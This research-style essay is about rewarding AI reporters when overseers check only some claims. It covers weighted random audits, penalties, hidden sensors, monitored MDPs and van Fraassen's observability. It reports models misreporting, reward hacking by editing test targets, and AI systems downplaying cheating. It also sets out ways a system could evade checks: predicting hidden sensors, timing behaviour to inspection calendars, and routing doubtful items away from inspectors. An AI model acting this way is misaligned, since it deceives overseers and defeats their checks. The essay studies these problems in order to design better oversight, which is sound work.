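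The reasoning that models write before they answer gives some further evidence. The news site Forkast describes findings on GPT-5.6 Sol by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In its reasoning, the model described some of its own strategies as cheating, but it often played them down or left them out of its summaries for users. In these cases the model represented the difference between what it did and what the task allowed, so they were not blind habits like the cooling system's. It also had the information to report truthfully but didn't.

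OpenAI uses "verbalized metagaming" to mean a model's written reasoning about how its work will be graded or rewarded. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than GPT-5.5, in both training tasks and evaluations. We would expect a model that planned to interfere with the readings to reason this way, but training may have encouraged the reasoning itself, if thinking about the grader tended to raise the reward. A model can also think about how its work will be graded and still do the work properly.

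Planning to pass a test is also much more limited than pursuing a long-term goal of one's own. In the cases Anthropic found, Mythos 5.1 was trying to complete the user's task, not pursue an independent goal, and monitoring found no strategic deception over long periods. METR's cheating cases look similar, since the model was trying to get a better result on the task it was given. So the evidence supports short-range planning, probably built on habits that training rewarded, more than any lasting plan to mislead overseers. Even short-range planning is enough to make a reading false, and a reporter trained on that reading would still get more reward for repeating it than for telling the truth.

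## What checking or training would bring the two standards together?

If overseers drew shipments at random after the reporter had answered, reporter B could not tell which ones they would check, so it would have to be right about all 1,000 to be sure of passing. On average, the rewards would then favour being right about every claim, checked or not. This works only under four conditions. Delayed consequences, unread channels and altered sensors each violate one of them.

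### Rewarding a random sample

Suppose the overseers check each claim with a known probability p, which is greater than zero. For a checked claim, they work out the usual reward r and pay r/p. For an unchecked claim, they pay nothing. Before the draw, the expected reward for any claim is

p × (r/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = r

The claim's average reward is what it would earn if the overseers checked everything. Each adjustment to the parameters is proportional to the reward, so the average adjustment is also the same as it would be with complete checking. Survey statisticians have long used this kind of weighting, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952.

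In the cold store, p is 0.12, so the weight is 1/0.12 = 8.33 and a checked claim scores either +8.33 or −8.33. Over a month, the expected total is 1,000 for a reporter that is right about every shipment and 900 − 100 = 800 for one that always answers "stayed cold".

When every claim has the same probability p of being checked, dividing by p multiplies all the rewards by the same number, and developers could get the same effect from a larger step size. The benefit then comes from choosing the checked claims at random. The division matters when the probabilities differ. If the overseers check half of the fish shipments but only 5% of the vegetable shipments, an unweighted reward gives a vegetable shipment a tenth of the influence of a fish shipment. Dividing the fish rewards by 0.5 and the vegetable rewards by 0.05 makes their influence equal.

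The drawback is noise. The variance of the weighted reward is

r²/p − r² = r² × (1 − p)/p

This is 7.33 times r² at p = 0.12, 99 times r² at p = 0.01, and zero with complete checking.

### The four conditions

The calculation assumes that:

- every claim can be drawn
- the draw does not depend on the report
- the reading is true
- the reading arrives before the developers set the reward

| Failure | Condition it breaks | Effect on the reward |
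|---|---|---|
| Delayed consequences | The reading arrives before the reward | Overseers have to pay for a forecast of the result |
| Unread channels | Every claim can be drawn | p is 0, so true and false claims both earn nothing |
| Altered sensors | The reading is true | The reporter earns the full reward for agreeing with a false reading |

No weight can make up for p = 0, because r/0 is undefined. Weighting also doesn't protect against a false reading, because the reporter earns 8.33 for repeating it. If the false readings follow a pattern the system can learn, Friedl and colleagues' theorem applies and training favours an evaluation simulator. Simulated hindsight provides a reading in time, but that reading is a prediction and may be false.

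Overseers can easily make the draw depend on the report, which none of the three failures does. Suppose fluent explanations reassure them so much that they check only 3% of the claims that come with one, but still divide by 0.12. A false claim with a fluent explanation then has an expected reward of 0.03 × (−8.33) = −0.25 instead of −1. Requiring the draw to be independent of the report is slightly stricter than necessary, because overseers could check some kinds of report more often than others if they knew the probability for each kind and divided by it.

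Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers cannot, in general, avoid paying for true readings by looking for errors in the records they already have. Their proof concerns an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The training record contains the questions, the answers, the checker's verdicts and everything about the system's parameters. This record would look the same if all the accepted answers were correct, so a monitor that uses only the record would raise the alarm just as often when nothing was wrong. They also prove that no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. Audits that reveal whether some of the accepted answers are correct remove this obstacle. In the paper's language-model experiment, training on the checker's verdicts raised the reward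 while correctness fell, and a correction based on partial audits reversed the trend.

### When unchecked good news counts as true

The weighted scheme pays nothing for unchecked claims. In practice, a company may well take good news at face value. Suppose that "stayed cold" earns 1 unless a check proves it false, in which case the reporter loses L. Reporting that a shipment got warm earns 0. If the reporter knows that a shipment got warm, a false "stayed cold" has an expected reward of

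(1 − p) × 1 − p × L

Honest reporting earns at least as much reward as dishonest reporting when the penalty L is at least (1 − p)/p. At p = 0.12 the penalty must be at least 7.33, and at p = 0.01 at least 99. At p = 0 no penalty is large enough, because it is never applied.

An unsure reporter needs a stronger deterrent. If it thinks the probability that the shipment got warm is w, saying "stayed cold" has an expected reward of 1 − w × p × (1 + L). With L at 7.33, this comes to 1 − w, so "stayed cold" has the higher expected reward unless the reporter is certain that the shipment got warm. L has to be 15.67 to make "got warm" the better answer whenever it is more likely than not.

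Too large a penalty causes the opposite problem. With L at 99 and p still at 0.12, the reporter does best by saying "got warm" whenever the chance that a shipment got warm is above about 8%. Since 10% of shipments get warm, a reporter with no other information would say "got warm" about every shipment.

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested penalties of this kind on language models. In one task, the model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equalled a target. A simple test used the target written in the model's own file, so the model could cheat by changing that target. A stronger check used the original target. Training started from a version of the model that cheated on about a quarter of its attempts.

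An uncaught cheat earned a reward of 1.2, and an honest failure earned 0.2. In one run, Li and colleagues checked 28% of the passing answers, choosing groups of answers at random, and gave caught cheats −0.8. Cheating still had an expected reward of 0.72 × 1.2 − 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.64, more than an honest failure earned. By the end of the run, the model was cheating on about half its attempts. When they weighted the penalty by the probability of a check, a caught cheat earned −5.94, which lowered the expected reward of cheating to −0.8. Cheating then fell below 1% in all three runs.

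On new problems, the models trained with weighted penalties were 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points less accurate than models trained with a method that does not reproduce complete checking even on average. That method used the smaller penalty of −0.8 but concentrated its checks on groups in which few answers had passed, where an uncaught cheat would gain most. Checking every passing answer gave about the same accuracy as this method, so Li and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of the weighted penalties mainly to the noise, not to the attempt to imitate complete checking.

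They also found that a common training step can undo the weighting. Many algorithms divide the rewards for a group of answers by their standard deviation. One very large penalty increases the standard deviation, which limits the penalty's effect and makes every other answer in the group look good by comparison, including any undetected cheats. In a single run with this step added, the model was still cheating on 19% of its attempts at the end.

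### Frequent checks or severe penalties

According to the penalty calculation, rare checks with a huge penalty should work as well as frequent checks with a modest one. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this on a small language model that they trained to score highly with a reward model. They audited some of its rewards at random, replacing them with scores from two better reward models, minus a fine if the original score had been much too high. They varied the audit probability and the fine together so that their product was always 1. Other language models then judged how often the trained model's answers were better than its answers before this training.

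| Probability of an audit | Size of the fine | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large fines, which barely improved on no audits. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise, because a few heavily fined answers dominated each update when audits were rare. More frequent audits also put more good scores into training, but auditing at a 5% rate without fines raised the share only to 68.0%. The models had one to two billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for much larger models.

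Wang and colleagues also tried auditing only the answers on which two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed amount, so whether an answer was audited depended on what the model reported. Per audit, this worked about as well as random auditing. Slightly more answers fell just below the threshold than under random auditing, which could mean the model was learning to avoid audits, but the difference was within the margin of error.

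The overseers' own incentives can also undermine a penalty. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model an AI system that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check them. The system has a reason to be honest when

probability of an audit × (reward for honesty − reward when caught) > extra gain from misleading

With the cold store's numbers, this gives the same threshold for L. But audits cost money, and an auditor who rarely finds an error has little reason to keep looking. If a large penalty makes false reports rare, the cold store's managers may cut the number of checks, and would then need a larger penalty. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards of both the system and the auditor during training. In their programming experiments, this reduced hallucinations by up to 52%.

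### What a correct average leaves open

The weighted reward is correct on average over many draws, but training uses a limited number of them. If the overseers draw each shipment separately with probability 0.12, they will check an average of 12 of the 100 warm shipments each month, but 9 to 15 would be normal. Over many months these differences mostly even out.

Rare disasters are harder to deal with. Suppose one shipment in 10,000 carries a dangerous contaminant that the reporter should have noticed. The store handles 12,000 shipments a year, so it receives about 1.2 contaminated ones, and random checks find one about every seven years. The expected reward still fully accounts for the contaminated shipments, but in most years the training includes no example of one. If the overseers knew which shipments were riskiest, they could check those more often and reduce the weights on those shipments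 to match.

The calculation also covers only the claims that the overseers could have picked to check during training. If the company later opens a second building or starts to store vaccines, a reporter with a perfect record may rely on patterns that no longer hold. Continued random checks would eventually reveal this, but only after the first mistakes.

### Held-out sensors

When a system can alter the readings, the overseers need another way to get accurate ones. One proposal is to install sensors that the system does not know about and keep their readings out of its training data. In the cold store, the company could hide temperature loggers in a few crates chosen at random. If the cooling system had learned to blow cold air at the thermometer on the wall, the loggers would show that the crates were warm.

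Christiano replies that a reporter may learn to predict the hidden sensors too. A human simulator could work out what all the sensors would show and then give the answer a person would reach from the full set. This might take little more computation than predicting one sensor. The system could notice the extra sensors, or infer from the developers' past behaviour where they tend to put them. It would not have to be certain that a sensor existed, because it could allow for the possibility.

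Supporters answer that developers control the training data, so a system whose training ended before the loggers existed is unlikely to have a strategy for fooling them. This seems right the first time the loggers are used. But if developers use the loggers to set rewards, or keep changing the system until the loggers show good results, the loggers become part of training and lose much of their value. Held-out sensors are therefore more useful as an occasional test than as a regular source of reward.

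A more ambitious version would train a model to predict what any described sensor would show in any position, even if nobody has built that sensor. But every training example would involve a real sensor. If the model can detect that a sensor does not exist, it might treat the request as a sign that something unusual is happening. It might also predict what the sensor would show after the system had found and altered it.

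Christiano claims only that these failures are possible, not that they are likely. A few hidden loggers could still be well worth the money for a company that wants to catch a cooling system cheating with a fan.

### Rewards that exist even when nobody sees them

In the simple training formula, an unchecked answer has a reward of zero. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024), an action has a reward even when the agent doesn't see it. The paper builds on the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step, where what happens next depends only on the current situation and the agent's action. It adds a monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the reward for each action. The agent's goal is to maximise the total reward, including rewards it never sees.

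Their example is a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. The robot gets no feedback, but the spill still counts against it. It should not conclude that all behaviour is equally good when nobody is watching, or that damaging the sensors is a good way to avoid criticism. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can switch a monitor on but incurs a penalty for doing so. Once the agent knows where the reward is, its best policy is to go there with the monitor off, since it receives the reward even when it can't see it.

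This goal is much closer to van Fraassen's standard than to passing checks, because unseen results count in full. But an agent can be given this goal without knowing what the unseen rewards are. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem solvable if some policy is best whatever the unseen rewards are, and unsolvable otherwise. In the extreme "hopeless" case, any policy could be the best one.

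*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) offers a cautious algorithm for unsolvable problems. The algorithm first tries hard to observe every reward it can, then assumes the worst about any it has never seen. For example, an agent might know that one path leads to gold and another to a snake, while a third leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, and the agent can never observe which. The agent takes the gold, even if the third path in fact leads to the treasure.

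Kazemipour and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many steps the algorithm needs to reliably do nearly as well as this cautious policy. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the lowest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If the overseers check half as often, the limit doubles. In one small grid world, the monitor showed the agent rewards only 5% of the time even when it was on. The agent still learned the best cautious policy, though much more slowly, and it needed about 30% fewer steps if it was given a model of the monitor in advance.

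For the cold store's back room, where p is 0, a reporter following this approach would never report "stayed cold". That would prevent false reassurance, but the company would not learn which crates were warm. The algorithm also needs a monitor that either shows the true reward or hides it. Kazemipour and colleagues assume this explicitly, so their guarantee does not cover altered sensors.

### Describing a better overseer

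*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to get better answers from imperfect feedback. Developers label each training question with a description of how the evaluator will judge the answer. When they deploy the system, they replace that label with a description of a better evaluator than any used in training. The cold store might label some claims "the overseer reads the thermometer at the dock" and others "the overseer opens the crate". It would then use the reporter with the label "the overseer knows the temperature of every crate". A reporter that had learned to give whatever answer the described overseer would accept should now tell the truth.

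In the first experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a small language model on political writing with a progressive or conservative slant. They labelled each text with its slant and tested the model with the label "unbiased", which it had not seen in training. They trained a second version without labels and a third with randomly assigned labels. Another language model judged 1,350 pairs of answers to requests from opposite political sides.

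| Version of the model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Slanted texts, no labels | 49.8% |
| Slanted texts, random labels | 49.4% |
| Slanted texts, correct labels | 64.8% |
| No training on slanted texts | 82.0% |

The correct labels undid a little under half of the damage from the slanted texts. The untrained model was much more even-handed, although it refused requests more often. Closely related models wrote the training texts and judged the results, so Harris and colleagues treat the figures as evidence of the effect's direction, not its precise size.

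The second experiment is closer to factual reporting. A model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. It received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 for accepting one. The label gave the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage, which ranged from 33% to 100% in training and was 0% in the test. With correct labels, the rate of wrongly accepted answers was 21.6% and accuracy was 73.8%. Without labels, the figures were 47.9% and 51.5%, and with random labels they were 47.6% and 48.4%.

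These averages combine two different outcomes. In six of the nine runs with correct labels, the model learned to respond strongly to the label, while in the other three it kept its original tendency to agree with the user. The task was also easier than it looks, because for about half of the range of labels used in training, rejecting a wrong answer earned a higher reward than accepting it. The model had therefore already been trained on examples in which the evaluator favoured the truth, and only had to continue the pattern. A company whose thermometers all gave the same false reading could not provide such examples.

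Harris and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that the labels may describe the evaluation inaccurately, in which case the system would learn from the errors. They reply that it is easier to describe how one judges answers than to judge them perfectly. The second is that the system may not treat an ideal evaluator as a real possibility. It might use the label only as a clue to which real evaluator is at work, much as a predictor might not model a sensor that nobody has built. Harris and colleagues expect the label to have some influence anyway, but say they are uncertain.

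Failures like those in the three runs would be a practical problem in the cold store. The labels looked the same in all nine runs, and Harris and colleagues could identify the failures because they knew the correct answer to every sum. To find out which kind of reporter it had, the company would have to open randomly chosen crates and compare their temperatures with the reports.

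## What makes an unchecked fact observable?

The company can open only some of its crates. Calling the temperature in an unopened crate observable is a claim about what people would have found if they had opened it. Van Fraassen's guide to observability is much the same, though it doesn't use the word "would". He says that something is observable if there are circumstances in which, if it is present to us, we observe it. He offers this as a rough guide for avoiding mistakes, not a definition.

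### Whose senses count

The guide concerns the unaided senses. Van Fraassen holds that someone looking into a microscope sees an image, not a cell. Beek (2007), in *Can Modal Agnosticism Save Constructive Empiricism?*, recounts van Fraassen's comparison between a jet's vapour trail and a particle's track in a cloud chamber. In both cases we see a trail and infer what made it. We could also see the jet itself, but not the particle, so only the jet is observable.

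Whether something is observable therefore depends on the thing itself, not on how anyone learned of it. Overseers mostly read instruments, but a crate of fish that stood at 15°C for a day is still observable even if they know about it only from a log, because a person in the store could have felt that it was warm. The company's 5°C limit is a harder case, since nobody can tell 4.9°C from 5.1°C by hand. Van Fraassen accepts that "observable" is vague but thinks the term is useful as long as there are clear cases on both sides. The cold store example uses a slightly broader standard than his, because it treats a person holding a thermometer as suitably placed.

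Restricting observation to the unaided senses has some practical use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes van Fraassen's comparison between a microscope image and the reflection of a tree in water. We can see the tree, the water and the reflection, and check that they line up as they should. We can't do this for a single-celled animal under a microscope, because we never see the animal without the instrument. A temperature log for a warm crate is like the reflection, because an overseer who doubts it can touch the crate. If the log recorded something unobservable, the overseer could compare it only with readings from other instruments.

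Monton and van Fraassen (2003) write in *Constructive Empiricism and Modal Nominalism* that "observable" is also short for "observable by us". "Us" means our epistemic community, the group whose science is in question. Van Fraassen sees the human body as a kind of measuring apparatus, and the "able" in "observable" refers to its limits, which scientists have to discover by research. The community could change if humans evolved, met extraterrestrials or found a way to communicate with dolphins.

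### The trouble with "would"

Muller (2005, not the Müller of the black-box papers) describes a problem with the guide's wording in *The Deep Black Sea*. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Nobody has stood in front of a neutrino at the centre of the sun, so "if it is in front of us, we see it" comes out true and the neutrino counts as observable. In the same way, "if an overseer opened this crate, the overseer found it warm" is true of every unopened crate, including the cold ones. To avoid this, the guide has to be about what we would see if the thing were in front of us.

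But van Fraassen also denies that statements about what would have happened are, in general, objectively true or false. In *What's Really Wrong with Constructive Empiricism?* (2000), the philosopher James Ladyman argues that if what counts as observable depended on which theory someone held, it would be arbitrary to believe only a theory's claims about observable things. So there must be a fact about whether a thing is observable, and for a thing nobody ever observes, this seems to be a fact about what would happen in circumstances that never arise. Ladyman concludes that constructive empiricists need objective facts about possibility, which belong to the metaphysics they hoped to avoid. On this view, "the overseer would have seen the fault by looking" states a fact beyond everything that actually happened in the store.

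Monton and van Fraassen reply that ordinary facts are enough. Someone might say, "If you had looked in that drawer you would have seen the letter," and explain that the letter is in the drawer. That fact, together with some generalisations about light and eyesight, makes the claim true even if nobody ever opens the drawer. They also describe a former neighbour of van Fraassen's, whose research, funded by the Canadian armed forces, was to find out which gun flashes are visible at night from within rifle range. The neighbour had to measure such things as the duration and intensity of the flash, the humidity and the surrounding light. The result would also apply to flashes that nobody saw, and the armed forces were not asking about other possible worlds.

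This makes the claim easy to support for the overseer. The crate was at 15°C, its lid could be removed, and human hands can feel the difference between 15°C and 4°C, so an overseer who had opened it and felt inside would have noticed.

Ladyman (2004), in *Constructive Empiricism and Modal Metaphysics*, objected that this reply needs the generalisations to be more than summaries of what has happened so far, since such summaries imply nothing about a case that never arose. A regularity has implications for such a case only if it is a law that reflects how the world really is, and van Fraassen does not believe in laws of that kind. Ladyman also pointed out that we rely on claims about what would have happened when we conclude that something is absent. We are sure that there are no dragons because we would have seen them if they had been present to us.

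This second point matters in the cold store because an overseer who opens a crate, notices nothing wrong and passes it is assuming that a fault would have been noticeable. The first point matters too, because the company learned what spoiled fish smells like from crates that people had opened. If a supplier changes to airtight packaging, the old generalisation may fail for the crates that stay shut. We can see this risk without settling the metaphysics of laws, but Monton and van Fraassen's reply is only as reliable as the generalisations it uses.

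### Muller's and Dicken's ways out

Muller tries to define observability without using "would". On this definition, an object is observable if, for each member of our community, the wave theory of light has a model (a situation the theory allows) in which that person is in front of the object and sees it. The definition covers only sight, so a crate's warmth would count as observable through its visible effects, such as melted ice.

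The definition also answers an objection from the philosopher Stathis Psillos. He argued that if we may imagine a person travelling to Jupiter, we may also imagine one shrunk enough to move through the bloodstream, which would make blood cells observable. Muller's models include only the eyes of actual people, so imagining a shrunken person does not change what is observable.

Muller then defines "would" separately. The statement "If the overseer were in front of the crate, the overseer would see the fault" is true if the theory has at least one model with the overseer in front of the crate, and the overseer sees the fault in every such model. This is stricter than observability, which requires only one model in which the overseer sees the fault. Suppose the fish in the middle of a crate has spoiled while the top layer looks fresh. The fault is observable because someone could unpack the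 crate, but it is false that an overseer would have seen it just by lifting the lid. If a company defends its reporter by saying "no inspector would have noticed," it may be right about the inspection it had in mind, but the reporter may still have been wrong about something observable.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dicken (2007) suggests that constructive empiricists keep the word "would" as it is but change their attitude to claims that use it. They should accept claims about what we would observe in the way they accept the rest of a theory, relying on them and talking as if they were true without believing in whatever possibilities would make them true. An overseer could follow this advice when deciding where to send inspectors. Following it is more awkward if the company fines a supplier because an inspector "would have seen" the fault, since the supplier can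 fairly ask whether the company believes that claim.

Beek proposes another option, borrowed from the philosopher John Divers. "The overseer would have seen the fault" can be read as denying that there is a relevant possible world in which the overseer looks and fails to see it. A person can deny that such a world exists without believing that any other possible world does. The overseer can then assert the claim outright, though there are still many plain statements about what is merely possible that the overseer cannot assert.

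### Facts that only an AI system can detect

Paul Churchland (1985) imagined beings like us except that they are born with an electron microscope attached to the left eye. They would count viruses among the things they see. A person looking through an ordinary electron microscope is in much the same position, yet van Fraassen says this person does not observe viruses. To Churchland, the difference between this person and the imagined beings seemed too slight to matter.

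Van Fraassen replied that whether we can observe viruses depends on whether these beings already belong to our epistemic community. If they do, viruses are observable by us. If they don't, we should describe them as humans with microscopes attached, and treat their reports like those of a person using a microscope. *Humanoids and Dolphins’ Not-Science* defends van Fraassen's apparent reluctance to enlarge the community as modesty, since science is one human activity among many. In *The Day of the Dolphins*, van Fraassen also considers implanted devices and "smart detectors", and grants that such cases raise real problems for views like his.

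Suppose the cold store's reporter has a chemical sensor and detects a gas too faint for anyone to smell. If the reporter is not one of us, its statement about the gas is a reading, and the gas is not observable to the overseers, though they may still have good reason to believe the reading.

In his 2024 reply to Dellsén's objection about widening what can be observed, van Fraassen imagines a community whose new members report things the original members can't perceive. He thinks the original members may reasonably withhold belief when they can't reproduce a report with instruments and it conflicts with the accepted theory. By the same reasoning, overseers with their own gas detector could test the reporter's claim, and without one they could reasonably wait before giving up a well-supported view because of it.

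Overseers have another reason not to count the reporter as one of "us". If its detections counted as observations, overseers would be judging its reports partly against its own detections.

Much of what only an AI system notices is still observable, however. A system might find one warm hour in ten million lines of temperature logs. No person has the time or attention to read them all, but someone standing by the crate during that hour could have felt the warmth. That makes the warm hour observable under van Fraassen's guide, which doesn't consider whether overseers have enough time or attention to find it. A reporter that denied the warm hour would therefore not be empirically adequate.

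### What it would have taken to find out

Van Fraassen's standard treats all unobserved observable facts alike, but an overseer has reason to distinguish them. The grading below is a new proposal and does not come from the philosophers above. It sorts facts by the last moment when someone could have acted to learn them. The numbers divide the 700 shipments a month that nobody ever looks into, assuming as before that one in ten is warm.

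| What finding out would have taken | Last chance to act | Example | Shipments | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an existing record | While the record exists | A logger saved the temperatures to a file that nobody opens | 400 | 40 |
| Acting before a trace was lost | Between the event and the loss | Ice packs melted, and staff refroze them the next morning | 200 | 20 |
| Installing an instrument beforehand | Before the event | The room had no thermometer and the warmth left no sign | 100 | 10 |

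The company could still discover 40 of the 70 warm shipments this afternoon. It is too late to discover the other 30, however much the company spends, although it could catch more next month by inspecting sooner and buying thermometers.

An unchecked fact can also stop being observable. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, a temperature that anyone could have looked up in June may be impossible to recover by August.

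The claim that somebody would have found out is also less certain for the cases further down the table. An unopened file is like the letter in the drawer because the number is already in it. For the room without a thermometer, we have to imagine that someone installed one and that everything else stayed the same.

### When looking changes the fact

Sometimes other things would also have been different if someone had checked. Suppose the cooling system has access to the staff calendar. It lets the back room warm to 12°C on most nights but starts cooling it the evening before an inspection. At 3 a.m. last Tuesday, the crates were at 12°C and nobody was there. Would an inspector have found them warm?

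Monton and van Fraassen discuss a question of this kind, whether a bomb would have exploded if someone had pulled the pin. That person might answer no, because they would only have pulled it after disarming the bomb. The questioner is holding fixed that the bomb was live, and the person answering is not. In the cold store, the inspector would have found warm crates if we hold fixed what the system did that night, but cold ones if we let the system respond to an entry in the calendar. Both answers are reasonable, so an overseer who asks the question needs to say what to hold fixed.

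The crates' temperature does not depend on the choice. As in the gun flash example, a crate at 12°C has the properties that let a person feel its warmth, so its warmth was observable at 3 a.m. A report that the crate was cold then was wrong, even if every scheduled inspection would have found it cold.

Muller's harder example is a sample of solid helium in a tank at about 10 degrees above absolute zero and 15,000 times atmospheric pressure. It would evaporate as soon as anyone opened the window. No human could survive in the conditions the sample needs, so Muller leaves it undecided whether the sample is observable. An inspector, by contrast, can stand in a room with a warm crate. The obstacle there is the system's advance notice of the visit, which the company can remove by leaving the visit off the calendar. Crates take hours to cool, so the system could not hide the warmth once the inspector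 was at the door. A logger that the system can't detect would also work, and someone could read its record later.

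## Should a reporter answer for facts that nobody will ever observe?

Suppose a crate was at 12°C at 3 a.m. and nobody ever finds out. Its warmth was still observable, so a report that it was cold fails the standard of empirical adequacy, which requires a report to fit all observable facts. The report still meets the standard of manifest adequacy, which requires it to fit only the facts that someone actually observes. Which standard a reporter should have to meet is a separate question.

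### From the observable to the observed

Van Fraassen argues against believing that a theory is true when one could believe only that it is empirically adequate. Any observation that counted against the theory's empirical adequacy would also count against its truth, and no observation could count against its truth alone. Someone who also believes in the electrons the theory describes therefore holds an extra belief that experience can never test. In a 1985 essay, van Fraassen described holding such a belief as a show of courage that amounts to "empty strutting and posturing".

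Asay and Bordner turn van Fraassen's argument against his own position, which restates Railton's challenge in van Fraassen's terms. They replace "true" with "empirically adequate", and "empirically adequate" with "comprehensively manifestly adequate". In the revised argument, someone who believes what a theory implies about all swans, not just the ones somebody sees, holds an extra belief that experience can never test.

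In the cold store, the extra belief would be about the 700 shipments that nobody ever inspects. An empiricist who avoids untestable beliefs seems to be limited to beliefs about the other 300.

In *Should the Empiricist be a Constructive Empiricist?*, Alspector-Kelly notes that van Fraassen thinks empiricists are obliged, not just permitted, to believe only what a theory says about observable things. But many weaker beliefs fit the same evidence, such as the belief that a theory is right only about observable events between the first human observation and the last. If empiricists must always choose the weaker belief, they must believe even less than van Fraassen recommends. Otherwise, their empiricism does not require them to give up belief in electrons.

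Van Fraassen answers that everyone has to draw a line between scepticism and leaps of faith, and that the limit of possible evidence is a sensible place for it. Alspector-Kelly replies that the line between observable and unobservable does not mark that limit. Nobody can now directly observe the distant past, yet van Fraassen is not sceptical about it. We learn about early hominids from fossils, much as we learn about invisible particles from how they jostle smoke.

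Gava (2019), in *A Modest Refutation of Manifestationalism*, thinks the two steps are not parallel. Going from observed swans to unobserved ones adds only more swans, whereas going from observable things to electrons adds a new kind of thing, with all the metaphysics that comes with it. The step to the unobserved is therefore less extravagant, but that is not evidence for taking it.

### Rosen's archaeologist

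Most philosophers who discuss manifestationalism reject it, largely because of a thought experiment that Rosen published in 1994. In the experiment, an archaeologist has a theory that fits all the evidence collected so far about Etruscan urns. Only one site remains unexplored. The archaeologist has the sole licence to dig there, but could also destroy it so that nobody can ever inspect it.

A real scientist would dig, which makes sense if science aims at empirical adequacy. The theory then has to fit the buried urns whether or not anyone sees them, so destroying the site would not improve the fit. If science aims only to fit the urns that people observe, digging looks like a pointless risk. It might turn up the one urn that doesn't fit the theory, while destroying the site would guarantee that the theory fits every urn anyone ever observes. Rosen concludes that manifestationalism encourages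 "ostrich-like ducking at crucial moments" and makes much of ordinary science look irrational. Monton and van Fraassen agree, and this is why they stop at what is observable rather than retreating to what people actually observe.

Asay and Bordner make five replies, and Gava answers each. One is that the theory is not yet manifestly adequate, because it also has to fit future observations, so digging cannot spoil a success that the archaeologist has already achieved. Another is that people would go on observing other things after the site was destroyed, including the psychological effects on archaeologists of blowing up their own sites. Gava answers both by pointing out that every theory has an intended domain. Nobody expects a theory of urns to cover the psychology of archaeologists, and once the last site is gone there will be no new urns for it to fit.

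Asay and Bordner also doubt that the archaeologist could know enough to reason as Rosen suggests. If there are urns at the site, the potters who made them observed them long ago. Those observations count too, and the archaeologist cannot know that the theory fits them. Gava objects that Rosen's story already includes both the buried urns and a theory that fits the evidence so far. This does not fully answer the point about the potters, since destroying the site would hide their observations without undoing them. But the problem would not arise if the site instead held fossils of an animal that died out before there were people, because nobody would ever have observed them.

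A stronger reply is that Rosen mistakes the goal of science, which is to end up with an adequate theory, not to protect the current one. If the dig turns up an urn that conflicts with the archaeologist's theory, the archaeologist can adopt a theory that fits it. Gava answers that manifestationalism still gives the archaeologist no reason to dig, because someone who destroyed the site would also end up with a manifestly adequate theory of urns. A realist or a constructive empiricist, by contrast, has to dig to test their theory.

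Asay and Bordner rely most on the reply that nobody can derive instructions from the aim of a practice. Chess aims at checkmate, but that does not explain why anyone plays it. Similarly, whether to dig depends on whether the archaeologist wants to know about the urns. They add that if aims did imply instructions, constructive empiricists ought to breed humans with duller senses, so that theories had fewer observable things to fit. Gava replies that breeding would not help, because what is observable now would remain so, and that Rosen's argument needs the view only to permit destroying evidence, not to require it. A view of science is already in trouble if destroying evidence is a perfectly good way to succeed by its standards. Dellsén (2024), in *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, adds that even if manifestationalism implies nothing about what the archaeologist should do, it does imply which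 choice makes success more likely.

### When the answer is already fixed

None of these philosophers discusses AI reporters, so the comparison that follows is new. It matters because an archaeologist can switch theories after the dig, but a reporter may be unable to change the answer it gave.

Suppose the cold store's reporter has stated that a certain crate stayed cold and cannot change its answer. It earns 1 unless somebody finds that the crate got warm, in which case it loses 7.33, the penalty that went with checking 12% of claims. The same system assigns crates to lorries. It can leave this one for the inspector or send it straight to a customer who never complains. If the probability that the crate got warm is w, leaving it for the inspector has an expected reward of

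(1 − w) × 1 − w × 7.33 = 1 − 8.33w

Sending the crate away earns 1, while the alternative earns 0.17 at w = 0.1. Sending it away is better whenever w is above zero. An archaeologist who can switch theories can succeed either way, so digging doesn't hurt their chances, but for this reporter an inspection can only reduce the reward.

The reply about switching theories therefore fails here. The reply about future observations also fails, because a report on one crate has an even narrower domain than a theory of urns, and there may be nothing left to observe once somebody has eaten the fish. The problem can arise even if the reporter doesn't know that the crate was warm. The less sure the reporter is that the crate stayed cold, the more it gains by avoiding the inspector.

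The point about the potters applies to the standard but not to the reward. If a warehouse worker felt the warm crate and told nobody, somebody has observed the warmth, so the report is already not manifestly adequate. The reporter still keeps its reward, because the overseers never learn what the worker felt.

The reply that other observations will always turn up is slightly stronger. If a crate leaves early, the overseers can see a gap in the inspection schedule. If they treat a missing crate as a warm one, sending it away no longer has any advantage.

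Asay and Bordner may well be right that a scientist can accept an account of the aim of science without being motivated by it. A reward is different because it is meant to change behaviour. Training would make the system send doubtful crates away more often.

Rosen's objection is therefore stronger against this reward than against manifestationalism, but it applies only if the system can influence what people observe. A reporter that just answers questions cannot destroy a site. However, many systems now act as well as report, and METR and others have caught some of them interfering with checks on their own work.

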